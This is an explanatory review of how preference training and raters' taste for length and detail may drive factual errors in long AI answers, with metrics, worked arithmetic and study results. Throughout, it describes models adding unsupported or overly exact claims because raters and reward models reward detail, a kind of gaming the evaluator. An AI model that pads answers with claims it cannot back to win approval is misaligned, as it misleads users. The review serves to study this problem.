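# Rewarding detail and informativeness as a cause of factual errors in long AI answers

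## How assistants are trained on preferences and how errors in long answers are counted

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Their answers often run to several paragraphs, and a paragraph of factual prose can contain a dozen or more separate claims. Some of these claims are false or unsupported, even though they are worded as confidently as the rest. Such claims are usually called hallucinations.

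Late in training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This is a suspected cause of factual errors in long answers, because people tend to prefer answers that look detailed and informative. A more detailed answer makes more claims, and each added claim could be wrong. Judging how many errors this causes requires knowing how preferences are used in training and how researchers count the errors in a long answer.

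### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Training starts with a very large body of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token. The resulting model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the three further steps that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and later work has largely followed that outline.

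In the first step, fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write these answers, and the dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. In the second step, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Any two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

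OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Raters also ranked each answer as a whole. In the evaluations, they recorded hallucination with a single yes or no for the entire answer, so an answer with one wrong date got the same mark as an answer with ten.

The comparisons then serve to fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice:

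$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two answers, *r* is the score, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The chance that a rater prefers the first answer depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

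That formula does not include the reason for a choice. If raters pick the more detailed of two answers more than half the time and fail to notice that some of the details are false, the scores that best fit their choices will rise with detail, whether true or false.

In the third step the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the model towards answers with high scores. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the goal as maximising the expected score minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the model's answer probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model (usually the model as it stood after fine-tuning). This problem has an exact solution:

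$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal trained model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the score. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give a plain answer or a detailed one. If the detailed answer scores 0.3 higher, the ideal trained model is e³, or about 20, times as likely to give it as the plain one. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the example illustrates how a slight preference among raters could become a strong tendency in the model.

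Many developers now skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that trains on the comparisons directly. The trick is to turn the formula above around, so that it expresses the score through the model's own probabilities. One term in the rearranged formula is hopelessly expensive to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the remainder into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss, where *y*_c is the chosen answer and *y*_r the rejected one:

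$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising the loss makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The comparison again covers the whole text, so training reinforces any invented detail in the chosen answer along with the rest.

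The rater is often an AI judge, meaning a language model prompted to score or compare answers. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, a language model grades each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and its judgments determine which answers are used as preferred and rejected examples in training. Human feedback is still central to the training of assistants, according to *Who's in Charge?* (2026). Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI data have little noise but more systematic bias. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) lists response length among the superficial features that can sway an AI judge.

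### Counting the errors in a long answer

A long answer is seldom simply right or wrong. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported with unsupported information. They therefore broke each biography into atomic facts, "short statements that each contain one piece of information", and asked of every one whether Wikipedia supports it. An average ChatGPT biography contained about 35 such claims, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. (That was the ChatGPT of early 2023; newer models do much better.)

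Wikipedia omits many true facts, so later methods used web search. SAFE, from 2024, rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, drops claims judged irrelevant, and runs several Google searches before a language model judges the claim. VeriScore, a simpler alternative introduced in *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, leaving out advice, opinion and fiction. It uses each claim as a search query and has a language model compare the claim with up to ten results.

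VeriScore labels each claim "supported" or "unsupported", but unsupported claims are much more often unconfirmed than refuted. When Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against the search results, the results supported 55% and contradicted only 2.8%. For the remaining 42% or so, the results were inconclusive, because they didn't cover part of the claim or the claim was too vague to check.

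Four numbers follow from these verdicts. Let *T* be the number of claims in an answer and *S* the number with support. The detail level is *S*. The error count is *T* − *S*. Factual precision is the supported share, *P* = *S*/*T*. Precision alone is easy to game, since an answer consisting of one safe claim scores 100%, and so SAFE introduced F1@K, which VeriScore adopted. It sets a target of *K* supported claims, defines recall as *R* = *S*/*K* (capped at 1), and combines the two:

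$$F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A biography of an invented person might read, "Elna Brandvik was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1911. She studied in Oslo, taught in Tromsø for twenty years and published a flora of Svalbard in 1954. She won a national science prize in 1961." It splits into ten claims: that she was Norwegian, was a botanist, was born in Bergen, was born in 1911, studied in Oslo, taught in Tromsø, taught there for twenty years, published the flora, published it in 1954, and won the prize in 1961. If a search supports all but the twenty years and the prize, the detail level is 8, the error count is 2 and the precision is 0.8. With *K* set at 16, recall is 0.5 and F1@K is 0.8/1.3, or 0.62.

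The table sets this biography beside its own first sentence, and beside a longer version with ten further claims, of which six have support.

| Version | Claims | Detail level | Error count | Precision | F1@K, K = 16 | F1@K, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence only | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| As written | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Longer | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

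The longer version has three times as many errors as the original, yet it gets the best F1@K at *K* = 16. At *K* = 8 it scores below the original, because supported claims beyond the eighth earn no credit. The choice of *K* therefore determines how much the score rewards detail, and *K* has no objectively correct value. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rescored one model's unchanged biographies at different values of *K* and found that F1@K fell from 0.44 at *K* = 5 to 0.33 at *K* = 29. The error count and precision are the figures to use when judging whether detail causes errors, because F1@K itself rewards detail up to *K* supported claims.

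Detail level also differs from length. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that adding hallucinations can make an answer longer without changing the number of supported claims.

### What checking costs, and how far to trust it

Checking claims by hand is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, or about $4 per biography. Checking both answers in a comparison would therefore cost about $8, while the preference itself costs about $1 at the low end of Lambert's range. Few buyers of preference data are likely to pay for that on every pair.

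Software is cheaper, though not always quick. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that SAFE takes 28.7 minutes and costs $0.49 per answer when its steps run one after another, mainly because it repeats the search five times for each claim. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer until Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. At that speed, a checker can score answers during training, which was not feasible with SAFE as first built.

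Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access judge 786 claims from biographies. The automatic version of FActScore agreed with the majority vote on 70% of the claims, and SAFE agreed on 84%. FActScore's lower agreement came mostly from true claims that the one Wikipedia page it consulted did not mention.

The October 2026 audit by Amatya and colleagues, part of a re-examination of five methods for making models more factual, is a more revealing test of VeriScore. Two of them independently labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both had labelled for support, which suggests the task is hard even with the evidence on the screen. On the 203 claims where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The sample deliberately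 held similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so 84% is not the accuracy to expect on ordinary answers.

The imbalance in VeriScore's errors matters more than the headline figure. If VeriScore accepts 60 of 100 claims and the audit's rates carry over, about 14 of the 40 rejected claims would in fact have support, and about 2 of the accepted ones would lack it. The true error count would be near 28 instead of 40, so automatic checkers probably overcount errors. Comparing two answers under the same checker removes some of this problem, but perhaps not all. If longer answers include more obscure facts, which are harder to confirm by search, a checker will wrongly reject more of their true claims and make detail look more harmful than it is.

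Measured precision also depends on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote at length. Precision figures from studies with different checkers are not comparable, and only differences within one study deserve much weight.

### Two readings of the same suspicion

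The main hypothesis is that rewarding detail is itself a cause of hallucination, because models respond to raters' and reward models' preference for detail by making claims they cannot support. The rival hypothesis is that rewarding detail is harmless, even useful, as long as someone notices the false claims, and does damage only because raters cannot check them. The difficulty of checking supports the rival hypothesis. Verifying 35 claims takes far more work than forming an impression of a biography, and Chen and colleagues argue that AI judges do not solve this problem, since even the strongest models struggle to assess the factuality of a long answer.

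A toy calculation shows where the readings part. Let a rater add *b* points for every claim that passes as true and subtract *c* points for every claim caught as false, and let *d* be the detection rate, the chance of catching a false claim. A model that has probability *p* of being right about some detail gains on average by including it whenever

$$(1-p)\,d < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

When *b* and *c* are equal and the detection rate *d* is 40%, the model gains on average from adding any claim, even one it has made up. This case supports the rival reading, which attributes the errors to *d*. But if detection rises to 100%, the model still gains from any claim it is more than 50% sure of, so it will keep adding claims of which nearly half may be false. Removing those requires a smaller reward for detail or a heavier penalty for error. Real raters do not calculate scores this way, and the sizes of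 *b*, *c* and *d* in practice have to be measured. The most direct test is to have software check every claim while keeping the reward for detail, and see whether the error count still rises.

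## How more detail produces more errors

A more detailed answer makes more claims, and its claims may also be less reliable on average. Either change adds errors, and a little arithmetic separates them. The error count is the number of claims *T* times the error rate *q*, where *q* is one minus the factual precision. If an answer goes from *T*₀ claims at rate *q*₀ to *T*₁ claims at rate *q*₁, the change in errors is

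$$T_1q_1 - T_0q_0 = \underbrace{(T_1-T_0)\,q_0}_{\text{volume effect}} + \underbrace{T_1\,(q_1-q_0)}_{\text{rate effect}}$$

The volume effect is the number of errors the extra claims would add if they were as reliable as the original ones. The rate effect is the number of errors beyond that.

Take the invented botanist Elna Brandvik again. Her original biography made ten claims, two of them without support, and the longer version made twenty, six of them without support. The error rate rose from 20% to 30%. The volume effect is 10 × 0.2, or two errors, and the rate effect is 20 × 0.1, also two errors. The overall rate understates how poor the additions were, since four of the ten new claims lacked support, twice the old share. (The split depends partly on convention: if the extra claims are multiplied by the new rate instead of the old one, volume accounts for three of the four added errors.)

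The two effects call for different responses. Under a pure volume effect, halving an answer removes the same proportion of true and false claims, so reducing errors always means losing a proportionate amount of information. Under a rate effect, some claims are more likely to be false than others, and omitting the less reliable ones removes a larger share of the errors than of the true claims.

Both effects seem to be present in OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3, a safety report that accompanies the model. o3 tended to make more claims overall than the earlier o1, and so more correct ones and more false ones. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for o1. If both figures are shares of all questions, o3 attempted 92% of them and o1 63%, and the share of attempts that were wrong rose from 25% for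 o1 to 36% for o3. More attempts would then account for about 7 of the 17 extra points in the hallucination rate, and the higher error rate per attempt for about 10.

### Why error-free answers become rare

Many evaluations record only whether an answer contains any error at all. That score is very sensitive to the number of claims. If each claim is correct with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that all *T* claims are correct is *P* to the power *T*:

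| Precision | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% | 13% |
| 97% | 74% | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 1% |

If 97% of claims are correct, increasing the number of claims per answer from 10 to 50 cuts the share of error-free answers from 74% to 22%, even though each claim is as reliable as before. A fall in that share is therefore weak evidence that the error rate per claim has risen.

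The formula is approximate because errors cluster in answers on difficult subjects. Suppose half of all 50-claim answers have a precision of 100% and the other half 94%. Average precision is still 97%, but about 52% of the answers are free of errors, rather than the 22% the formula gives.

The same arithmetic explains why reducing the error rate of single claims produces a smaller reduction in the share of answers with an error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) reports that, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The pattern would be similar for answers of 50 claims if the error rate per claim fell from 3% to 2%. The share of answers with at least one error would fall from 78% to 64%, a relative drop of 19%.

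Correlations between length and hallucination need the same care. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of one model's responses with a hallucination rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A constant error rate per claim would produce the same rise if the longest responses made about six times as many claims as the shortest. Pooling several models creates another problem, because it mixes the effect of length with differences in model quality. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that describe chest X-rays, hallucinations affected 97% of the longest fifth of outputs, but the rate was higher in the shortest fifth (59%) than in the next fifth (35%) because one weak model wrote very short outputs.

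### Precision at 100 words and at 500

Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner test, putting the same questions to GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and varying only the requested length. They asked for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, and told the model to write around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. They checked the answers with BAFE, a tool they built that compares each claim with a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search for any claim the page does not support. BAFE agreed with the human majority on 89% of claims, a higher rate than SAFE's, at about a seventh of the cost.

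Precision on the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. These declines are modest, but they mean that the error rate rose by more than 60% in both cases, from 5.5% to 9.5% for biographies and from 1.9% to 3.1% for the other subjects.

If GPT-4o makes 15 claims per hundred words at every length, a 100-word biography has 0.8 errors on average and a 500-word one has 7.1. Precision falls by only four points, but the error count grows almost ninefold. Of the 6.3 added errors, 3.3 come from the volume effect and would have occurred with no loss of precision, while 3.0 come from the rate effect. Roughly one in ten of the 60 added claims is wrong, about double the rate in the short version. The figure of 15 claims is an assumption, but any constant density would give the same proportional split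 between the two effects.

The size of the rate effect is less certain than that of the volume effect. BAFE disagreed with people on 11% of claims, which is more than the four-point fall. Like other checkers, it may also reject more true claims in long answers than in short ones.

Earlier work had not settled whether precision falls with length. According to Zhao and colleagues, the 2024 paper that introduced SAFE reported lower precision in longer outputs but did not study it systematically, and two other teams found more errors in the later parts of generated text. However, Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that longer descriptions of images did not contain more hallucinations. Their result may not conflict with the others, because it concerns objects in a picture given to the model rather than facts the model has to recall.

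### Do errors spread, or do reliable facts run out?

Precision might fall with length because early errors lead to later ones, because a model writes less accurately as the preceding text gets longer, or because it states its most reliable facts first and then has to use less reliable ones. Zhao and colleagues tested all three explanations on the biographies.

For error propagation, they turned each biography into a series of zeros and ones, with *x*ₜ = 1 where claim *t* lacks support, and computed how strongly each value correlates with the value *k* places later:

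$$r_k = \frac{d_1d_{1+k} + d_2d_{2+k} + \dots + d_{N-k}d_N}{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_N^2}$$

Here *N* is the number of claims, and *d*ₜ is *x*ₜ minus the share of claims without support. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims (*k* = 1) and close to zero at greater distances. With an overall error rate of 9%, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is wrong about 18% of the time after a false claim and 8% of the time after a true one. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. So did the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, though its correlation between neighbours was somewhat stronger, at 0.18.

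A correlation cannot show whether one error causes the next, so they also planted errors. They took the first sentence of each biography, falsified a detail in it (such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943) and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision in the first sentence dropped from 97.1% to 83.0%, as intended. Precision in the second sentence was 91.5% with the planted error and 92.0% without it. Across everything after the first sentence, it was 91.2% with the planted error and 90.8% without it. Early mistakes of this kind apparently have little effect on the accuracy of what follows. However, it is easy to continue a biography accurately after a wrong birth date, and a wrong profession or a confusion between two people with the same name might well cause more errors.

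In a test of the effect of preceding text, GPT-4o wrote 100 to 500 words on a person's early life or personal life, followed by about 200 words on the person's career. Precision was measured only for the career section, and it stayed close to 92.5%. As the opening section grew longer, precision fell from 92.50% to 92.26% when the opening covered early life and rose from 92.49% to 92.79% when it covered personal life.

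The remaining possible cause was that the model runs out of reliable facts. To test this, Zhao and colleagues compared two pairs of 400-word texts. In the first pair, one text covered only early life and the other only career. In the second, each text gave about 200 words to each topic. Both pairs had the same total length and balance of topics, but the single-topic texts had to cover their topic in twice the depth. Precision was 86.0% for the single-topic texts and 88.3% for the mixed ones. For early life and personal life, it was 82.5% and 85.4%. The gap was between 2.2 and 2.9 points for every pair of topics, which is more than the 1.7 points separating 200-word from 500-word biographies in the main experiment. The effect is therefore large enough to explain the decline, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that running out of reliable facts is the primary cause.

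The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not directly test the model's knowledge, and one of the paper's examples fits the conclusion poorly. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly says he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009. The 100-word version says he held that office from February 2010. Since the shorter text gave a different date, the model had not run out of dates for this appointment.

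*Only Say What You Know* provides independent support. In its method, a model labels its own reasoning steps as reliable or unreliable before answering. Relabelling unreliable steps as reliable made the answers longer, and the reverse change shortened them. At least in this system, answer length depends on how much of the reasoning is labelled reliable.

Running out of known facts cannot fully explain errors in tasks where the facts are supplied. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) had models summarise documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They divided each summary into fifths and scored every claim from 0 to 1 by how strongly the source document supports it. In long summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, the first fifth scored between 0.73 and 0.77 and the last fifth between 0.58 and 0.69, depending on the length of the document. Scores for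 summaries written by people dipped in the middle but recovered at the end, so the late decline is not simply a property of summaries.

Yang and colleagues suspect that summaries get worse towards the end because of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. As a summary grew, most of the models they tested attended more to their own text and less to the source. Mistral 7B did not, and its summaries mostly did not get worse towards the end. This pattern is suggestive, but it is a correlation across four models. The explanation also fits poorly with the finding that preceding text made no difference to GPT-4o, although the longest summary was about 2,400 tokens, several times the length of the text before GPT-4o's career sections.

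Not all studies find that accuracy declines within an answer. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) examined outputs containing from a few claims to dozens and found no systematic rise in the hallucination rate towards the end. This is weaker evidence against exhaustion than it may seem, because a model that has planned a long answer can scatter doubtful details throughout, for example by adding an exact date to the opening sentence. Detecting the loss of precision would then require comparing whole answers of different lengths rather than positions within an answer.

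Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that a model keeps going after its reliable facts run out because it was fine-tuned on examples about things it never learned. The model cannot produce the right answer to such an example, so it learns what kind of answer is expected and gives that kind of answer whenever a question is unfamiliar. When they trained Llama 2 7B on correct answers to every quiz question, including unfamiliar ones, it guessed at unfamiliar questions. When the unfamiliar training questions had "I don't know" as the answer, it increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar questions. Spreading the same number of "I don't know" answers at random over the training questions did not have this effect, because the answers were then unrelated to unfamiliarity. By the same logic, a model trained on detailed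 biographies of people who barely appeared in its earlier training would learn to write detailed biographies of such people.

### Exact claims and coarse claims

An answer can also become less accurate when its claims become more exact, even if it makes no more of them. "Brandvik published her flora in 1954" is more likely to be wrong than "Brandvik published her flora in the 1950s", since the second is true whenever the first is. Each sentence makes one claim about the date, so moving from the decade to the year leaves *T* unchanged, and any added error is entirely a rate effect. The added exactness also earns no credit under the usual measures, because a correct year and a correct decade each raise the detail level by one.

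Psychologists described this trade-off between accuracy and informativeness long before language models. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster had people rank estimates of uncertain quantities in order of preference. Coarse estimates are more likely to be accurate but are less informative. The rankings fitted a model that adds a value for accuracy to a value for informativeness, so a less accurate estimate can rank higher if it is informative enough. People make the same compromise in their own answers. According to *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008), respondents who knew little often gave answers more exact than their confidence warranted, even when they were free to be vague. When "don't know" was available, they could use it to avoid the conflict between accuracy and informativeness.

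Language models show a similar tendency. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born and got 22 March, 19 May and 15 August, all in 1958. The model had evidently learned the year, which was right, but made up the day and month, presumably because birth dates are usually given in full.

To measure this on a larger scale, the researchers took about 12,000 questions and listed correct answers to each at several levels of detail, such as a town, its county and its country. Accepting the coarser answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 models by only about five points, because the models seldom gave coarse answers. The researchers then sampled several answers to each question and had a model state what the answers had in common. With this method, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by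 nearly 20 points.

The gain was greatest for obscure subjects. Accuracy on the most exact answer fell steeply as the subject's Wikipedia page got fewer views, while accuracy levelled off when correct answers at any level of detail were counted. Models often lack only the fine detail about little-known people and places, so demanding detail does the most harm there. Some of the coarse answers may be lucky guesses, though. Yona and colleagues point out that a Russian-sounding name is enough to guess that someone was born in Russia.

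Models released since then still do this, even with famous people. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, asked four recent open models for the birth and death dates of people on Wikipedia's list of its most important biographies. They then reduced each answer to the year, or to the century for the smallest model, without asking the models anything further. For the three models whose answers were reduced to the year, accuracy rose from 38% to 75% for Ministral 3 3B, from 61% to 84% for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 50% to 83% for Gemma 4 31B. Accuracy could only rise, because removing detail can't make a correct date wrong, but the size of the gain shows how many of the wrong dates had the right year. The figures overstate the gain a little, because an exact date counted as wrong whenever the reference listed only a year.

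How much information goes missing when a date shrinks to a year? Ellinger and Groh measure it by how far an answer narrows the possibilities, starting from a window of a thousand years:

$$G = \frac{\log(1000/\text{width of the answer in years})}{\log(1000 \times 365)}$$

A correct answer scores 1 if it gives the exact day, 0.54 if it gives only the year and 0.36 if it gives only the decade. A wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail. If a model is certain to be right about the year and has probability *p* of being right about the day, giving the full date scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average. This is higher than the 0.54 for giving only the year only if *p* is above 0.77. If a wrong date scored zero instead, the full date would score higher on average whenever *p* was above 0.54. If the scorer could not distinguish a wrong day from a right one, the full date would always score higher.

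Models learn at least some of this over-exactness in training. Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers per question from each model, then fine-tuned the model on the most exact value that at least 16 of the answers shared, or on "I don't know" where the answers had too little in common. Ministral's accuracy on dates rose to 70% without any cutting back of its answers afterwards. Results for places were mixed, and Ministral's accuracy on them fell by 12 percentage points.

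In a long answer, a model can choose how specific to make each claim. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models rate their confidence in each claim and replace doubtful claims with vaguer ones. They counted a description as more informative the fewer known entities fit it. Of about 12.4 million people in the database Wikidata, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Averaged over different shares of information kept, replacing doubtful claims gave an error rate 21% lower than deleting them on biographies, and 13% lower on other subjects. For GPT-5.2's biographies, the reduction was 36%.

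Most errors in long answers do not come from being too specific. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, took 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 prompts and wrote one less specific version of each. The evidence supported 92.3% of the original claims, leaving about 900 unsupported. Their automatic editor, which keeps each claim, makes it less specific or drops it, raised the supported share to 98.7% and cut the unsupported claims to about 150.

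They also calculated the result of perfect editing, which would keep every supported claim, about 10,800 of them, and replace an unsupported claim with its coarser version only where that version had support. This would leave 11,056 claims, so making claims vaguer would correct only about 250 of the 900 errors. For the other 650 or so, over 70% of the errors, the coarser version had no support either. A second, still vaguer version might have corrected some of these, but most look like claims that the model should have left out. For dates, by contrast, giving only the year turned about two thirds of Gemma's failures into correct answers.

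## How much length and detail count in human ratings

People who prefer the longer of two answers may like its extra words, its extra claims or its greater specificity. "Elna Brandvik was a botanist who came from Norway and whose birthplace was Bergen" has more words than "Elna Brandvik was a Norwegian botanist born in Bergen" but makes the same claims. Mentioning that she studied in Oslo adds a claim, while changing a date from "the 1950s" to "1954" makes an existing claim more specific.

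Only added claims or specificity can introduce factual errors. If raters cared only about length, a model could satisfy them with padding and stay just as accurate. But longer answers usually make more claims too, and most studies of human ratings measure only word count.

### Ratings of short answers

The most detailed analysis uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which crowdworkers wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these answers, which came from 21 models and had ratings from 1,396 people. They computed twelve features of each answer, such as its length and its use of lists, and fitted the equation

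$$s = \alpha_{\text{conversation}} + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_{\text{model}} + \pi_{\text{position}} + \varepsilon$$

Here *s* is the rating. The constant α differs for each conversation, so the analysis compares only answers that one person rated for one prompt. The terms μ and π account for differences between models and between positions on the screen, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Each β is the number of rating points associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in feature *x*.

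Length had the largest coefficient of the twelve (β = 5.56 points), followed by similarity to the prompt (3.69). Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.93 points higher, and refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers with ratings 2.14 points lower. Before the conversations, participants had been asked how much they cared about seven qualities, which included factuality and helpfulness but not length.

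In later turns, participants rated two answers from the same model, and length still went with higher ratings, at 1.84 points, so better models writing more can't fully explain the link. But length accounts for only a small part of the differences in ratings. The typical gap between a participant's highest and lowest rating for one prompt was 52 points, and all twelve features together raised the share of variation explained from 19.5% to 25.6%.

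Participants also rated their preferred answer on each of the seven qualities. They rated longer answers as slightly more "factual and informative" (a standardised association of 0.09), whereas the density of names and numbers made almost no difference (0.01). The first result is hard to interpret because a participant who found a long answer more informative, but no more likely to be true, would also have given it a higher score. Participants who rated factuality as more important gave length about the same weight as everyone else.

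In written comments, at least 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, and at least 7% asked for shorter ones. The true figures are probably higher, because the software that searched the comments caught only about a fifth of such requests. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, which suggests that the weight partly reflects a real preference and not just a careless habit.

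The main weakness of this evidence is that the answers were short. PRISM instructed the models to stay under 50 words, and the median answer had 57. At that length, an extra sentence can make an incomplete answer usable, so the finding may not apply to answers of several paragraphs. The models are also three years old, and nobody varied length experimentally, so longer answers may have been better in ways the twelve features do not capture.

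*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, had similar limits. It brought back 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025 and had each of them compare four models based on Llama 3.1. For the first answer in a conversation, each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. In a choice between two answers, one that was 100 characters longer would therefore win 61% of the time. First answers averaged between 262 and 355 characters, so 100 characters is about a third of an answer.

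### Votes on longer answers

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, provides evidence on how people rate longer answers. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use.

In August 2024 the site's operators tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added style terms to the formula:

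$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here β is the strength of each model, *z* is the difference between the two answers in some feature of style, and γ is the weight voters give that feature. For length, *z* is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, then normalised. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal (20/1,020, or 0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (20/60, or 0.33).

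Length had a weight of 0.249, and lists, headings and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. The adjustment moved some models a long way in the rankings:

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
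| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adjusting for formatting alone moved several models further than adjusting for length alone, even though the formatting weights are small. This is partly because long answers tend to have more lists and headings. When length is left out of the formula, the weight on lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111, so lists partly stand in for length. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later extended the method to emoji and tone, which lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7.

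These adjustments may remove too much. If a model writes longer answers because it works through problems properly, the formula counts some of that merit as style. LMSYS made this point about its own method, giving the example that step-by-step reasoning could make an answer both longer and better.

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, partly addressed this problem by controlling for accuracy. They used 128,317 Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, and had an AI judge score the accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. When two answers had the same accuracy score, formatting and model, but one was a standard deviation longer, the average voter chose the longer one 60% of the time. A standard deviation is roughly a tripling of length, since the middle 80% of answers ranged from 81 to 1,700 tokens.

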